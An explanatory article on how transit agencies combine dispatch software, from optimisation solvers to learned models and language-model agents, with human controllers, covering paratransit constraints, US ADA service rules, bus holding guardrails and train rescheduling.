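# Human oversight of automated routing and dispatch in public transit

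## Who runs transit service from day to day, and what the software decides

A public transit agency, the public body or company that provides the service, runs its buses, trains and vans to a plan, but the day rarely follows it. Riders cancel, a van breaks down, a bus loses four minutes at a crowded stop, or a late express catches up with a slower train. Traditionally, a person with a radio, a telephone and a good memory for the network has decided what to change in response. Software now proposes many of these decisions and makes some itself, while people at the control desk remain responsible for the service.

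Job titles vary across branches of transit. A controller is anyone who supervises service, at a desk or in the field, such as a van fleet dispatcher, a bus terminal supervisor, a train dispatcher or a rail signaller. A driver is the person at the controls of the vehicle. The common word "operator" is ambiguous in discussions of who decided what, because it can mean either the company or the driver.

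### Planning, dispatch and driving

Planning takes place before the day of service. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) describes train planning as months of expert preparation, after which specialists in operations centres revise the plan in near real time as trains fail or run late. The cycle is shorter in paratransit, the booked and shared transport for people whose disability keeps them off regular buses and trains. *A Task Decomposition Model for Dispatchers in Dynamic Scheduling* (Rahimi, Dessouky and colleagues, 2000) reports on about thirty hours in the control room of a Los Angeles-area provider, where one employee built "skeleton" routes the night before from trips riders had already booked. Of roughly 1,600 requests in 24 hours, about 700 were left for the dispatchers to place during the day.

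That same-day work is called dispatch, and it involves more than late bookings. *Dispatching Demand Response Transit Service* (Edrington and Arndt, 2009), a study of Texas agencies that run booked services, found that as much as 40% of the scheduled service changed on the day because of cancellations, no-shows, breakdowns, illness and late trips.

"Routing" in this field mostly means which vehicle serves which stops and in what order, rather than which streets it takes. In Los Angeles, for example, neither the dispatchers nor their software told drivers which streets to take.

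### Choosing a van for a booking

Suppose a rider who uses a wheelchair calls at one o'clock and wants a van at two. Every van already has a manifest, an ordered list of pick-ups and drop-offs. The dispatcher has to find a van with space for the wheelchair and a place in its manifest where the extra trip causes little disruption for the riders already on the list.

At the Los Angeles provider, the van dispatcher assigned trips to vans, aiming to do so at least 30 minutes before the pick-up. Dispatchers together handled about 200 active or imminent trips at once. One screen listed the unassigned trips by pick-up time, and another showed the vans on a map, but the map program sometimes took 30 seconds to respond, so the dispatchers did not use it in busy periods. They picked candidate vans largely from their own knowledge of the area. According to Rahimi and colleagues, the dispatchers considered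 the distance from the van to the rider, the distance from the rider's destination to the van's next pick-up, the chance of sharing the ride, and the driver's type of contract. The software calculated the length of the route before and after provisionally adding the trip.

Newer software takes over the search. *SmartTransit.AI* (2024) describes a system that university researchers built with the transit authority of Chattanooga, Tennessee. The system takes a new request along with each van's position, passengers and manifest, revises the manifests, and sends them directly to the drivers' tablets or phones. The agency can let the software assign trips or have it recommend assignments, and dispatchers can drag a trip from one van to another.

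### Holding a bus

Buses on a frequent route tend to bunch. A late bus has more people to pick up, so it spends longer at each stop and falls further behind, while the bus behind it has fewer to pick up and catches up. The usual remedy is to hold a bus at a stop or terminal when it is too close to the one ahead. Adjusting speeds between stops would also work in theory, but *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* (2025) gives practical reasons against it: drivers cannot reliably execute a 10% change of speed, slowing down in traffic can conflict with safety rules, and holding is easier to communicate and enforce.

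The decision traditionally falls to central controllers and to field supervisors at terminals or points along the route. Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025), in *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control*, point out that these people differ in experience and in what they can see, so that two supervisors in similar circumstances may produce very different outcomes. The simplest rule needs two numbers. One is the headway in front, the time since the previous bus left its mark on the stop; the other is the headway behind, the predicted time until the next bus arrives. The rule is

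hold = max((headway behind − headway in front) / 2, 0).

If a bus arrives 4 minutes after the one ahead and the next is 12 minutes behind, the rule sets a hold of 4 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes on either side. When the larger gap is in front, the rule sets no hold, since holding can only delay a bus. A supervisor at the kerb can time the gap ahead with a watch, but the gap behind has to be forecast from vehicle locations, and the hold must be worked out in the short time passengers take to get on and off. Holding a bus delays the passengers already on board, but riders further along the route may catch a bus they would have missed.

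### Re-ordering delayed trains

A train cannot steer around another one, so a delay on a busy line soon forces a decision about which train goes first. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, give the example of a fast train, three minutes late, that catches up with a slower, punctual one at a station. Either the slower train stays ahead and the fast one loses more time, or the slower train waits while the fast one overtakes it.

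At DB InfraGO, which manages Germany's main rail network, two controllers share this work. The train dispatcher monitors a corridor or a larger network and decides the order of trains. The signal setter, or signaller, handles the safety-related operation of a small area and carries out the dispatcher's decision. Existing systems can automatically detect that two trains will need the same track, but dispatchers have relied on experience or prepared scenarios to resolve the conflict. They have minutes at most before some options disappear, and their decisions also affect other areas, as when an overtaking in one area changes which trains meet on the single track in the next.

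ADA-PMB, the assistant that DB InfraGO is piloting, recommends changes of order, track or line to the train dispatcher. It usually looks about 20 minutes ahead, because too much changes over a longer period, and it has a limit of 60 seconds to find an answer.

### Three families of method

*Mathematical optimisation* starts from a formal statement of the choices to be made, the limits that apply, and a quantity to minimise or maximise. A general-purpose program called a solver then searches for the best choice. ADA-PMB chooses each train's path, its speed profile and the order of trains on each section to minimise total delay at passenger stops, taking train priorities into account. The solver also calculates a bound that no plan could beat. If the best plan so far causes 110 minutes of delay and the bound is 100, the plan is within about 9% of the best possible. ADA-PMB discards results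 with a gap above 10%. Zieger and Richta give the ability to measure a plan's quality as one reason to prefer optimisation to machine learning, since the network manager must not discriminate between train companies and has to be able to prove it. Computing effort grows faster than the size of the problem, so DB InfraGO has to divide its network into areas. Paratransit can use related techniques. *Paratransit Optimization with Constraint Programming* (2025) applies one in Savannah, Georgia, to plan riders' trips and crews' shifts together.

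*Monte Carlo tree search* suits decisions whose value depends on requests that have not yet come in. The nearest van may be the wrong one to send if its departure leaves a whole district uncovered for the afternoon. *An Online Approach to Solve the Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem* (2022) describes this method for paratransit. The program samples many chains of possible later requests and builds a separate tree of decisions for each chain, all starting from the current request. It spends most of its effort on branches that look promising or that it has hardly tried, and estimates what follows them with a quick rule that always takes the best immediate assignment. It then chooses the assignment with the best average result across the sampled chains. Chattanooga's software uses a method of this family for same-day trips. The dispatcher's screen can show very little of the search. In the survey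 for *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024), participants took the dispatcher's place and saw a map with an arrow from the chosen vehicle to the passenger.

*Reinforcement learning* does the heavy computing in advance, as *Mitigating Bus Bunching with Reinforcement Learning Enhanced by Semantic Stop Embedding* (2026) notes of bus control. A program is trained in a simulator, where it receives a numerical reward for good results and develops a decision rule that can be applied almost instantly in service. Rodriguez and colleagues trained such a rule to choose how long to hold a bus, in steps of 30 seconds. Its inputs are the headways around the bus, the bus's position along the route, and estimates of how many people are on board and boarding. The reward counts the waiting time saved and subtracts the extra waiting and riding time that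 the hold causes. A neural network learns to estimate the value of each possible hold, and the program picks the one with the highest estimate. Because the simulator can include drivers who ignore instructions, the rule can learn to allow for them, unlike a fixed formula.

Some systems combine these families. ADA-PMB gives its solver hints from a machine-learning model trained on earlier traffic situations. The solver does not have to use the hints, but good ones save time.

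### Language-model agents

The newest layer on top of these methods is the language model agent. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to data and tools, so that it can look up a vehicle or start a calculation and use the result in its next step.

Several vendors sold agents for transit control rooms in 2026. Their descriptions show what the products are for, but not how well they work. METRO Magazine's *Optibus Launches AI Agent Designed Specifically for Public Transit Operations* (2026) reports that Optibus Agent can locate vehicles, suggest responses to disruptions, find qualified drivers for open shifts and answer questions in ordinary language. Optibus says the agent uses the company's existing optimisation algorithms and that dispatchers make the final decisions during incidents. Via (2026) advertises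 an "AI Dispatch Agent" that ranks the possible assignments when a plan fails and shows the trade-offs. Spare's *AI built for the way transit actually runs* describes voice and chat agents that book and cancel trips for riders, and a separate engine that keeps re-optimising the schedule. Other tools only reduce the number of phone calls dispatchers have to answer. Thorpe (2025), in *Cities test AI to cut paratransit call congestion*, reports on a voice service in Colorado that handles routine calls, such as those from riders checking their pick-up window.

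Research systems show the same division of labour in more detail. In *LongBusBench* (2026), a test in a traffic simulator, a language-model agent supervises one bus route for eight hours and can make a decision every five minutes. The agent picks a holding programme from a menu, and conventional software applies it to every bus until the agent changes it. The agent never sets the hold for an individual bus. In one logged decision, the model took 15.6 seconds and chose the programme that the results of earlier test runs on the same route favoured. That delay hardly matters when decisions are five minutes apart, but it would matter more if a bus were standing at the stop waiting for the decision.

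*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review of this research, finds support for using language models to query data, interpret incidents and policies, suggest strategies, explain decisions and adjust settings within set limits. It finds no evidence that these models control traffic better than the specialist methods, which keep operational authority.

### How far automation has gone

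Paratransit software offers the most automation. Via's product lets dispatchers optimise a whole ride plan at once, and Via also lists assisted and fully manual assignment as options. In Via's example, a van breaks down with two riders on board, and the dispatcher clicks one button to have the software find new vehicles for all the remaining trips. Many control rooms work differently. Mass Transit's *RideCo technology helping to improve dispatch experience for transit operations* (2026) covers a webinar in which staff of RideCo, another vendor, described dispatchers who still rebuild schedules by hand after a breakdown, switching between systems and keeping much of the information in their heads. RideCo benefits from making older control rooms sound bad, but its description is close to what researchers saw in Los Angeles about 25 years earlier.

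Bus control is less automated. Rodriguez and colleagues describe agencies' control decisions as largely ad hoc and manual, and they found only two transport authorities, in Stockholm and Santiago, that had reported relying on real-time tools for headway control. In 2022 and 2023, they ran pilots of reinforcement learning on two Chicago routes, with supervisors still part of the process. To their knowledge, these pilots were the first live use of reinforcement learning in bus operations control.

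On the railways, Castagna and colleagues, who include staff of the Swiss Federal Railways, write that most dispatching still relies on human expertise. Their learned system nearly doubled the number of trains that reached their destinations compared with simpler methods, but only in a simulator with at most 80 trains, all running at the same speed. ADA-PMB is further along, with six active areas that each carry between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. As of 2025, its dispatchers read a recommendation in an extra window, searched for the trains in the main control system and then telephoned the signal setter. Zieger and Richta report that because of this procedure, good recommendations went unused when dispatchers were under heavy pressure, with many conflicts at once. DB InfraGO therefore plans to put the recommendations inside the control system, where the dispatcher and then the signal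 setter can each accept or reject them with a click.

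## Capacity and timing limits: hard constraints and preferences

Whether a controller should accept a recommendation depends partly on which limits the software treated as fixed. A *hard constraint* is a limit that no plan may break, such as the number of seats in a van. A *preference*, or soft constraint, is an aim the software may partly give up to gain something else, such as fewer miles. A *feasible plan* breaks no hard constraint, according to the data and estimates the software had at the time.

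A feasible plan can still be poor, for instance if it sends a van across the county for one rider. It can also fail on the road. *SmartTransit.AI* reports that during a pilot in Chattanooga on 10 August 2023, one driver reached the first pick-up late and then made up the time. The dispatchers' screen there flags both actual breaches and predicted late arrivals. Constraint compliance therefore needs to be checked both in the plan and in the service as run.

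### The paratransit model

Researchers call the underlying task the dial-a-ride problem. Golak and Schulz (2026) give its standard form in *Ride-time inequalities for the event-based formulation of the dial-a-ride problem*. A fleet of at most K identical vehicles, each with Q places, serves n requests. Each request has a pick-up point, a drop-off point, a number of passengers and, for each point, a time window that sets the earliest and latest time the stop may begin. The vehicles must collect every rider exactly once and stay within capacity, the time windows and a maximum ride time. All these limits are hard, and the solver looks for the cheapest routes that meet them.

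In that version the whole day's requests are available at the start. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* describes the same-day version, in which requests arrive one at a time:

- The *state* consists of the current route plans, the vehicles' locations, the requests already assigned to each vehicle, and the one request still waiting.
- An *action* assigns the waiting request to a vehicle. The program inserts the two new stops where they add the least travel time, and it does not move other riders between vans, so a fleet of five vans offers at most five actions.
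- A *transition* leads to the next state, with some probability, and brings a new predicted request.

An action is valid only if it meets two hard constraints, for every vehicle i and every request j:

occupancy(i) ≤ capacity(i)

drop-off time(j) − pick-up time(j) ≤ T_max

Here T_max is the longest time a rider may spend on board. The user or the engineer can add further hard constraints before planning starts. The program then compares the valid actions by a weighted reward:

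reward = w1 × (requests on board or completed ÷ requests assigned) + w2 × Σ(requested pick-up − actual pick-up) + w3 × Σ(requested drop-off − actual drop-off)

Punctuality is a preference in this formula. A pick-up that is 10 minutes late adds −10 to the first sum, and the weight w2 determines how much that matters against carrying more people. As written, a pick-up 10 minutes early also cancels out one that is 10 minutes late, although neither rider gets the time they asked for. An agency that rejects this trade can make the time window a hard constraint:

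earliest time ≤ actual time ≤ latest time

The Savannah model in *Paratransit Optimization with Constraint Programming* treats time windows as a hard constraint. Vans may wait for a window to open but may never arrive after it closes.

Timing limits also affect one another. *The Dial-a-Ride Problem in Primary Care with Flexible Scheduling* (2021) gives the example of a rider whose direct journey takes 30 minutes, whose ride may last at most 45, and who must arrive between 10:45 and 11:00. The pick-up must therefore fall between 10:00 and 10:30. Any earlier and the ride would be too long; any later and even a direct trip would arrive late. If the agency cut the ride limit to 40 minutes, the pick-up window would shrink to 10:05–10:30. Each added rule removes more plans. Nakao, Hiromori and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Nursing Care Taxi Dispatch Leveraging Integer Linear Programming Solvers*,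 found that feasible plans became increasingly sparse when they combined rules on wheelchairs, timing and which passengers may share a vehicle.

### When the clock starts

The meaning of a one-hour ride limit depends on when the ride is taken to start and end. Golak and Schulz measure from the end of boarding to the start of the drop-off stop. Boarding can take several minutes, and if it takes six, a "60-minute" ride lasts 66 minutes from the rider's point of view. The glossary in the National Academies' *ADA Paratransit Service Models* (2018) counts using the lift and securing the passenger as part of the stop, and notes that scheduling systems often allow different stop times for riders who walk and riders who do not.

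In the Chattanooga pilot, riders had to arrive within an hour of their *requested* pick-up time. A rider who asked for 10:00 and boarded at 10:15 could spend at most 45 minutes on the van, while one who boarded at 9:45 could spend 75. Two agencies that advertise a one-hour limit can offer quite different service if they measure the hour from different starting points.

### Where limits come from

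Some limits are physical. Each van in the Chattanooga pilot could carry at most eight passengers who walk and two who use wheelchairs. A single limit of ten passengers would allow a plan with three wheelchair users on board, so each kind of place needs its own limit.

No agency can exceed a physical limit to save miles, but its software may still score overcrowding as a penalty. *Variable Neighborhood Search Algorithms for the multi-depot dial-a-ride problem with heterogeneous vehicles* (2016) scores each draft plan by its total distance plus penalties for breaches of ride time, time windows, vehicle capacity and route length. Such penalties can help a program compare drafts, but capacity remains a hard constraint only if the program never releases a final plan with an overfull van.

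Other limits are agency policy. In Chattanooga, the service's rules allowed pick-ups up to 15 minutes before or after the requested time, and the software reads its constraints from a configuration file that the agency controls. Nakao and colleagues include bans on particular pairs of passengers riding together, for example to prevent infection or to protect riders from someone whose symptoms may make them dangerous to others. Policy limits can reduce the number of requests a service meets. In Savannah, shifts had to start exactly on the hour, and when the researchers dropped that rule, their model served 5% more requests. A manager who sees only the finished schedule would not know about this effect.

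Legal limits form another group, and US paratransit law shows how poorly some of them fit into a formula.

### US service rules

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 requires public agencies that run regular bus or rail routes to offer comparable paratransit, with exceptions such as commuter rail. The service rules are in section 37.131 of Title 49 of the federal regulations, which eCFR's *Paratransit as a Complement to Fixed Route Service* reproduces as of August 2026. The Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which funds and oversees local transit, explains them in its circular *Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA)* (2015).

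To a software engineer, a "capacity constraint" is the size of the van, but in section 37.131 of the regulation it means a forbidden restriction of service. The regulation bans caps on a person's trips, waiting lists, and any pattern of operation that significantly limits access, including substantial numbers of late pick-ups, refused trips, missed trips or excessively long rides. Official commentary, reprinted in Corada's *Capacity Constraints*, explains that waiting lists and trip caps hold down demand on the system's capacity. A vendor can truthfully claim that its software satisfies every capacity constraint in the engineer's sense while the agency using it imposes an illegal one by turning riders away.

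When a rider requests a trip the day before, the agency may negotiate the pick-up time but may not insist on one more than an hour before or after the time requested. The FTA adds that the rider's own schedule can narrow this range. If the rider finishes work at four, the agency can reasonably offer a pick-up between four and five, but not between three and four. A program that always searches an hour in both directions would treat the earlier hour as acceptable unless the booking clerk had recorded when the rider finishes work.

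Once the rider and the agency have agreed on a pick-up time, the van may arrive within a window around it. The Federal Transit Administration (FTA) considers windows longer than 30 minutes in total unacceptable. That limit comes from its guidance circular rather than from the regulation, and the FTA's *ADA Paratransit Service and Eligibility Requirements* (2016) notes that the circular creates no new requirements. For a 1:00 trip with 15 minutes on either side, the software may shift the expected arrival anywhere between 12:45 and 1:15 without telling the rider, for instance to fit in another passenger. To move the window itself, the agency needs the rider's agreement and must seek it no later than the day before the trip. If the rider refuses or does not answer, the original time stands.

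A *denial* is when the agency does not accept a next-day request, or can offer only a time outside the permitted hour, even if the rider accepts that time. A pick-up is *late* if the van comes after the pick-up window and the rider still boards. If the rider declines the late van, or no van comes, the agency has a *missed trip*. Agencies do not have to offer same-day bookings, so refusing one does not break the next-day rule.

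*Trip purpose.* The agency may not rank trips by purpose, either at booking or in dispatch, so a preference weight in the software that favoured medical visits over shopping would be unlawful. The software may still take account of an appointment time, because riders can ask for a drop-off time instead of a pick-up time.

The rules on lateness and long rides are harder to program, because the regulation applies to patterns across many trips and sets no number for "substantial". DREDF (2010), a disability-rights organisation, accepts in an FTA-funded guide that occasional late trips are inevitable. A hard constraint on a single plan cannot express a limit on patterns, so the agency also has to monitor results over time. The Federal Transit Administration recommends looking beyond overall averages, which can hide much worse punctuality for riders who need accessible vehicles. Delays from unforeseeable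 traffic do not count against the agency, but its schedules should allow for the usual rush hour. Otherwise, the software can keep producing plans that are feasible on its own estimates but leave riders waiting past their windows every morning.

The model's single T_max is also a problem because the legal standard compares ride length with the same journey by regular transit, including walking, waiting and changing vehicles. A one-hour paratransit trip is acceptable if the bus journey also takes an hour. The FTA considers a flat 90-minute maximum inappropriate for short trips, and a limit of twice the bus time inappropriate for long ones. Dial-a-ride models can give each rider a separate limit, either constant or proportional to the direct driving time. Separate limits are closer to the legal standard, although a multiple of driving time only approximates the journey time by bus.

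### An invented example with three vans

The following case is invented. A wheelchair user has booked a 10:00 pick-up, and the van may arrive until 10:30. The agency allows rides of up to 60 minutes. The dispatcher has three vans to consider:

- Van A is nearest, but another rider occupies its wheelchair position until 10:40.
- Van B can arrive at 10:20. The detour adds 4 miles and stretches another passenger's ride to 65 minutes.
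- Van C can arrive at 10:28. It adds 12 miles and breaks no limit.

If every limit is hard, only Van C is allowed. Van A has no place for the rider until ten minutes after the window closes, and Van B exceeds the ride-time limit by five minutes.

Now suppose the agency turns the ride limit into a preference and adds a penalty of half a mile for each excess minute. Van B's total is 4 + (5 × 0.5) = 6.5, compared with 12 for Van C, so the software recommends Van B. The vans, riders and traffic are the same as before, and only the treatment of the ride limit has changed.

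The result also depends on the penalty. Van B scores better if the penalty is below 1.6 miles per minute, and Van C scores better if it is above that. Ho, Szeto and colleagues, in *A Survey of Dial-a-ride Problems*, warn that plans built on weighted sums are highly sensitive to the weights. They consider the method suitable where each aim has an obvious value, such as the cost of a mile, and unsuitable where nobody can state the relative importance of the aims. A minute of a disabled passenger's time is hard to express in miles, so the figure of half a mile is a guess, though it could be mistaken for a measurement.

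A penalty also doesn't limit how long a ride can last. At half a mile per extra minute, Van B would still be chosen if the other passenger's ride lasted 75 minutes, since its total would be 11.5 miles. An agency that would accept small overruns but not large ones could penalize minutes 61 to 70 and forbid anything longer.

Another approach is to rank the aims, so that the software first minimises excess ride time and considers miles only to break ties. It then chooses Van C even if that adds 50 miles. Ho and colleagues note that a strict ranking keeps the decision-maker from examining such trade-offs. The software could instead show every plan that no other plan beats on all counts, here Van B and Van C, and let a person choose. This is easy with three vans, but Ho and colleagues warn that the full set is generally huge, which makes the method poorly suited to schedules that need frequent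 and prompt revision.

A very large penalty ranks one goal above another, which can make a preference almost as binding as a hard constraint. *A Branch-and-Cut algorithm for an urban dial-a-ride problem* (2022) sets the penalty for rejecting a passenger just above the total inconvenience of the worst possible plan without rejections. The software can still reject passengers, but never merely to make other people's rides more convenient.

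Van C has only two minutes to spare, compared with Van B's ten, so a slow traffic light or two could make it late. By choosing Van C, the only feasible plan, the agency avoids a five-minute overrun that was certain to happen for one passenger, but accepts some risk of a late pick-up for another. It could require a five-minute margin on every pick-up, but that would rule out Van C as well and leave no feasible plan.

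### When no plan is feasible

If Van C breaks down at 9:50, the dispatcher can refuse the trip, send Van A at 10:40, or send Van B and make the other passenger's ride longer than allowed.

Models handle this differently, usually without showing that a choice was made. The standard model described by Golak and Schulz has no solution, because it requires the fleet to serve everyone within every limit. The Savannah model leaves out as few trips as possible. If the software penalises long rides, it recommends Van B, just as it did when Van C was available, and the dispatcher gets no sign that the last feasible option has gone.

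How a model counts refusals is also a choice. In *A Branch-and-Cut algorithm for an urban dial-a-ride problem*, the penalty for refusing a booking grows with the number of passengers, so it is larger for a party of three than for a person travelling alone. The Savannah model serves all of a rider's connected trips or none, so that nobody is left at the hospital without a ride home. This protects riders but removes an option some might want. Under the FTA's guidance, a rider who can get only the return journey may accept it and find another way there. If the software counts every trip equally, it tends to drop the trips that use the most van time, which could mean refusing the same remote addresses every week. When eligible riders request next-day trips, those the software leaves out are legally denials.

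The three options in the invented case have different legal consequences. Because the rider booked ahead, refusing the ride now would count as a missed trip. The FTA would count two if the rider also had to give up the journey home. Van A would be late, and the rider would be free to decline it. Van B would exceed the agency's own 60-minute limit for the other passenger, but that passenger's ride would not be excessive under federal guidance if the same journey takes 65 minutes by bus. On these facts, Van B is the best option unless the overrun would make the other passenger miss an appointment.

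That exception is a good reason to involve the dispatcher. Experienced staff often know of constraints and customer preferences that nobody has expressed mathematically, which is why *SmartTransit.AI* lets them move trips by hand. The dispatcher can also call the passenger on Van B or ask the driver. The argument for leaving the choice to software is that it is quick and treats similar cases alike, while two people under pressure may decide them differently.

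The agency should decide in advance which limits can be relaxed, in what order and by how much, so that a dispatcher with ten minutes left does not have to invent a policy. Riders should have a say in that policy, and the Federal Transit Administration considers public input valuable when agencies set standards for ride length. The software can rank the options within the policy, provided it marks each breach and shows who would be affected. The dispatcher should make the final choice when the facts of the case matter. Neither the software nor the dispatcher should be able to waive a physical limit, and only the rider can waive the agreed time window.

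The dispatcher may also have options the model does not include. Many agencies keep spare vehicles and backup drivers for breakdowns, and some have contracts with other providers. A result of "no feasible plan" applies only to the vans the software was given, and adding one accessible vehicle may make a plan feasible.

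## How software is kept within the limits

An optimisation program can include an agency's hard limits in the mathematical problem, so that the solver accepts only plans that meet them. A tree search can discard forbidden assignments before it compares the rest. A learned model may not have learned any firm limits in training, so engineers often add a *guardrail*, a fixed rule that restricts or replaces the model's output before anyone acts on it.

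### Limits inside the model

ADA-PMB, the assistant that recommends changes to DB InfraGO's train dispatchers, has the limits inside its optimisation model. Zieger and Richta describe a run in roughly these steps:

1. The program collects the track layout, the positions of signals and stopping places, closed sections, the timetable, the trains' reported locations and the routes already set for them.
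2. It takes a snapshot of the situation and keeps only the trains and tracks in its area and time horizon. For each train it works out the possible routes and speed profiles, and which routes exclude one another. A train must be able to stop at every main signal and accelerate again, so even one stretch between two signals can have ten speed profiles.
3. It prepares hints for the solver. Much of the previous run's answer may still hold, so the program reuses what it can. For the remaining trains, a machine-learning model predicts a speed profile.
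4. The solver searches for the plan with the least delay for at most 60 seconds. The constraints cover passenger stops, running times, the order of trains and the technical conditions for safe operation. A plan therefore cannot settle one conflict by creating another inside the area.
5. The program drops the plan if it may be more than 10% worse than the best possible one.
6. It compares the remaining plan with the current state of the tracks and trains, tries to follow the planned speeds and times from there, and turns the result into recommendations.

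The 10% rule concerns the quality of a plan. A plan with a 15% gap may meet every constraint, but ADA-PMB still drops it because nobody can show that it is close to the best. Zieger and Richta give an example target for the whole system, which is that at least 90% of peak runs should finish within the 10% gap. Even a system that meets this target could leave the dispatcher without a new plan after one in ten peak runs.

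A bad hint from the learned model in step 3 wastes time but cannot loosen a limit. With a 60-second deadline, the wasted time can mean that no plan is ready.

The constraints also stop at the edge of the area. Suppose one area plans for a fast train to overtake a slow one, while the next area still expects them in the old order. Each plan is feasible, but the second area may keep an oncoming train waiting for both trains when a better crossing was available. To address this, DB InfraGO passes the planned times of trains entering an area to that area's next run. Information does not flow back, and the areas finish their runs at different times, so the plans may take several runs to settle.

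### Why DB InfraGO did not let a learned model decide

Zieger and Richta accept that machine learning may find good solutions, but they object that it is hard to prove that a learned model's plan is close to the best and hard to explain why the model chose it. With optimisation, if a freight company complains of discrimination because its train had to wait for a competitor's, DB InfraGO can respond with the objective, the constraints and the optimality gap. Zieger and Richta also reject simpler rules that settle conflicts two trains at a time, because each decision can cause further conflicts and the overall success is difficult to measure.

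This is a good reason to prefer optimisation, but a small gap does not prove that companies are treated equally. Suppose the best possible plan causes 100 minutes of delay. One alternative causes 104 minutes and delays company A's train, and another causes 106 and delays company B's. Both are within 10% of the best plan, so the gap is not enough to decide which company should bear the delay. To detect a bias, DB InfraGO would have to compare the delays assigned to each company over many decisions.

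The software's objective raises a similar problem. Naldini, Oddi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-organizing railway traffic management*, point out that competing companies may refuse to disclose what a delay costs them, because the figure could reveal their passenger numbers. A central system can then only minimise minutes of delay, even if a minute costs one company far more than another.

The solver is also hard to follow, and Zieger and Richta themselves call the commercial product they use a black box. The solver's advantage over a learned model is that an auditor can check the finished plan against the constraints and the bound without retracing the search.

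### Filtering assignments before a tree search

The paratransit program in *An Online Approach to Solve the Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem* applies its limits before the tree search begins. When a request arrives, the program tries to insert the new pick-up and drop-off into each van's existing route. It keeps a route only if the van has room, every pick-up comes before its drop-off, no pick-up is too early and no drop-off is too late. The search then compares the remaining assignments. Checking whether a request fits usually takes under a second, while the full search took a median of 38 to 49 seconds, depending on the size of the fleet. A booking clerk could therefore accept the trip while the rider is still on the phone and leave the choice of van for later.

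The program can also move waiting riders from one van to another, which makes the check harder. Suppose a van has 12 minutes to spare. It could fit either the new request, which would use 8 minutes, or a rider transferred from another van, who would use 7, but taking both would need 15 minutes and make someone late. With five vans there are about 10²² possible combinations of changes, far too many to test one by one.

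The researchers solve this by letting each van take part in only one change per decision. They prove that any combination built this way is feasible, because the program has already checked each van's new route and no van receives a second change that could invalidate it. The restriction also excludes some combinations that would have worked. Naldini and colleagues deal with the same difficulty on the railway by repairing plans afterwards. In their simulated system, each train proposes a plan for itself and its neighbours, the trains agree on compatible proposals, and the control centre resolves any conflicts left between trains that were too far apart to compare plans.

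The paratransit filter can also reject a request that would have fitted, because it inserts the two new stops into an existing route without trying every possible order of stops. On the day of travel, the rider loses a trip, and for a next-day booking the rejection would also be a denial under US rules. An agency should therefore have a slower program or a dispatcher recheck rejected requests.

Letting the software plan freely and removing the breaches afterwards would be simpler, but the method tested this way served the smallest share of requests of all those the researchers compared. It was a learned method designed for cargo deliveries, which penalises lateness but does not forbid it. The researchers deleted requests from its plans until no time window was broken. They name its soft time windows as one factor in the result. The comparison may understate the method's performance, since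 they had to write their own version and adapt it to passengers.

### Guardrails around a learned model

In the Chicago bus pilots, a neural network recommended how long to hold each bus. Rodriguez and colleagues added guardrails because such a network can produce poor recommendations when its inputs are missing or noisy, or in situations that did not occur in training. Some inputs are rough estimates, such as the number of people on board, which is estimated from historical averages and the current headway.

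The system works out a departure time as

departure = earliest departure + hold.

At a stop along the route, the earliest departure is the arrival time plus the time passengers need to get on and off. At the terminal it is

earliest departure = max(scheduled departure − early allowance, arrival + passenger time + minimum layover).

The terminal pilot let buses leave up to 4 minutes early. For example, a bus due out at 8:00 might arrive at 7:50 and need 2 minutes for passengers and a minimum layover of 6 minutes. The early allowance would let it leave at 7:56, but the passenger time and layover keep it until 7:58. The equation never allows a negative hold, so no recommendation can send the bus out too early or cut the driver's minimum layover.

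Lateness has a separate rule:

- hold = 0, if earliest departure > scheduled departure + late threshold
- hold = recommended hold, otherwise

The late threshold was 5 minutes in both pilots. The recommended hold comes from either the neural network or the even-headway rule, which sets it at half the difference between the gap behind and the gap in front.

Suppose a bus is 4 minutes behind the one ahead, and the next bus is 10 minutes behind it. The even-headway rule gives a hold of (10 − 4) / 2 = 3 minutes. The lateness rule, as printed, applies its 5-minute threshold only to how late the bus is before the hold. A bus that is ready to leave 3 minutes late therefore gets the full hold and leaves 6 minutes late. A bus that is ready 5½ minutes late gets no hold, so it leaves closer to its schedule than the bus that was ready sooner.

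A rule that limited the departure itself would be

hold = min(recommended hold, max(scheduled departure + late threshold − earliest departure, 0)).

In the example, this cuts the hold to 2 minutes. The bus leaves exactly 5 minutes late, with a gap of 6 minutes ahead of it and 8 minutes behind. The full hold would have made both gaps 7 minutes.

Rodriguez and colleagues describe a further cap, which shortens the neural network's holds to avoid excessive holding or lateness. They give no formula or figure for it, so it is unclear whether it would cut a 3-minute hold to 2 minutes, or whether it also covers holds from the even-headway rule. The software may handle the case correctly, and an agency considering such a system could check by running this example through it.

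The system also offers the even-headway rule's result as a fallback recommendation, in case the neural network fails or its advice looks wrong for the conditions. The rule needs little data, and a supervisor can check the calculation. However, both methods rely on the same forecast of the next bus. If that bus has been cancelled and the one after it is 20 minutes away, the correct hold is (20 − 4) / 2 = 8 minutes. Until someone records the cancellation, the rule still gives 3 minutes, and the neural network also uses the wrong gap. The Chicago app let garage staff enter cancellations directly and then recalculated the holds. A corrected hold may be long enough that the agency needs the cap on excessive holding.

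### Can a learned router guarantee a feasible plan?

A hold is a single number, so a guardrail can shorten it. A learned model that plans whole routes is harder to correct, because changing one stop affects all the stops after it. Naldini and colleagues write that learned methods appeal less to the people who would have to use them on the railway, partly because the models are opaque and do not guarantee feasible solutions.

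The usual remedy is a *mask*, which removes forbidden choices before the model picks one. Jacobsen, Lischka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Dial-a-Ride*, use one for a fleet of shared electric vehicles. Their model builds each route one stop at a time. It gives every possible next stop j a score, and the chance of choosing that stop is

P(j) = exp(score(j) + mask(j)) / Σ exp(score(k) + mask(k)),

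where the sum covers all stops k. The mask is 0 for a permitted stop and minus infinity for a forbidden one, which makes its probability exactly zero however high it scores. The mask blocks a drop-off before its pick-up, a pick-up that would overfill the vehicle, and a stop that would begin after its time window closes. It also blocks any stop that would leave the vehicle without enough charge to reach a charger or the depot, plus a small reserve.

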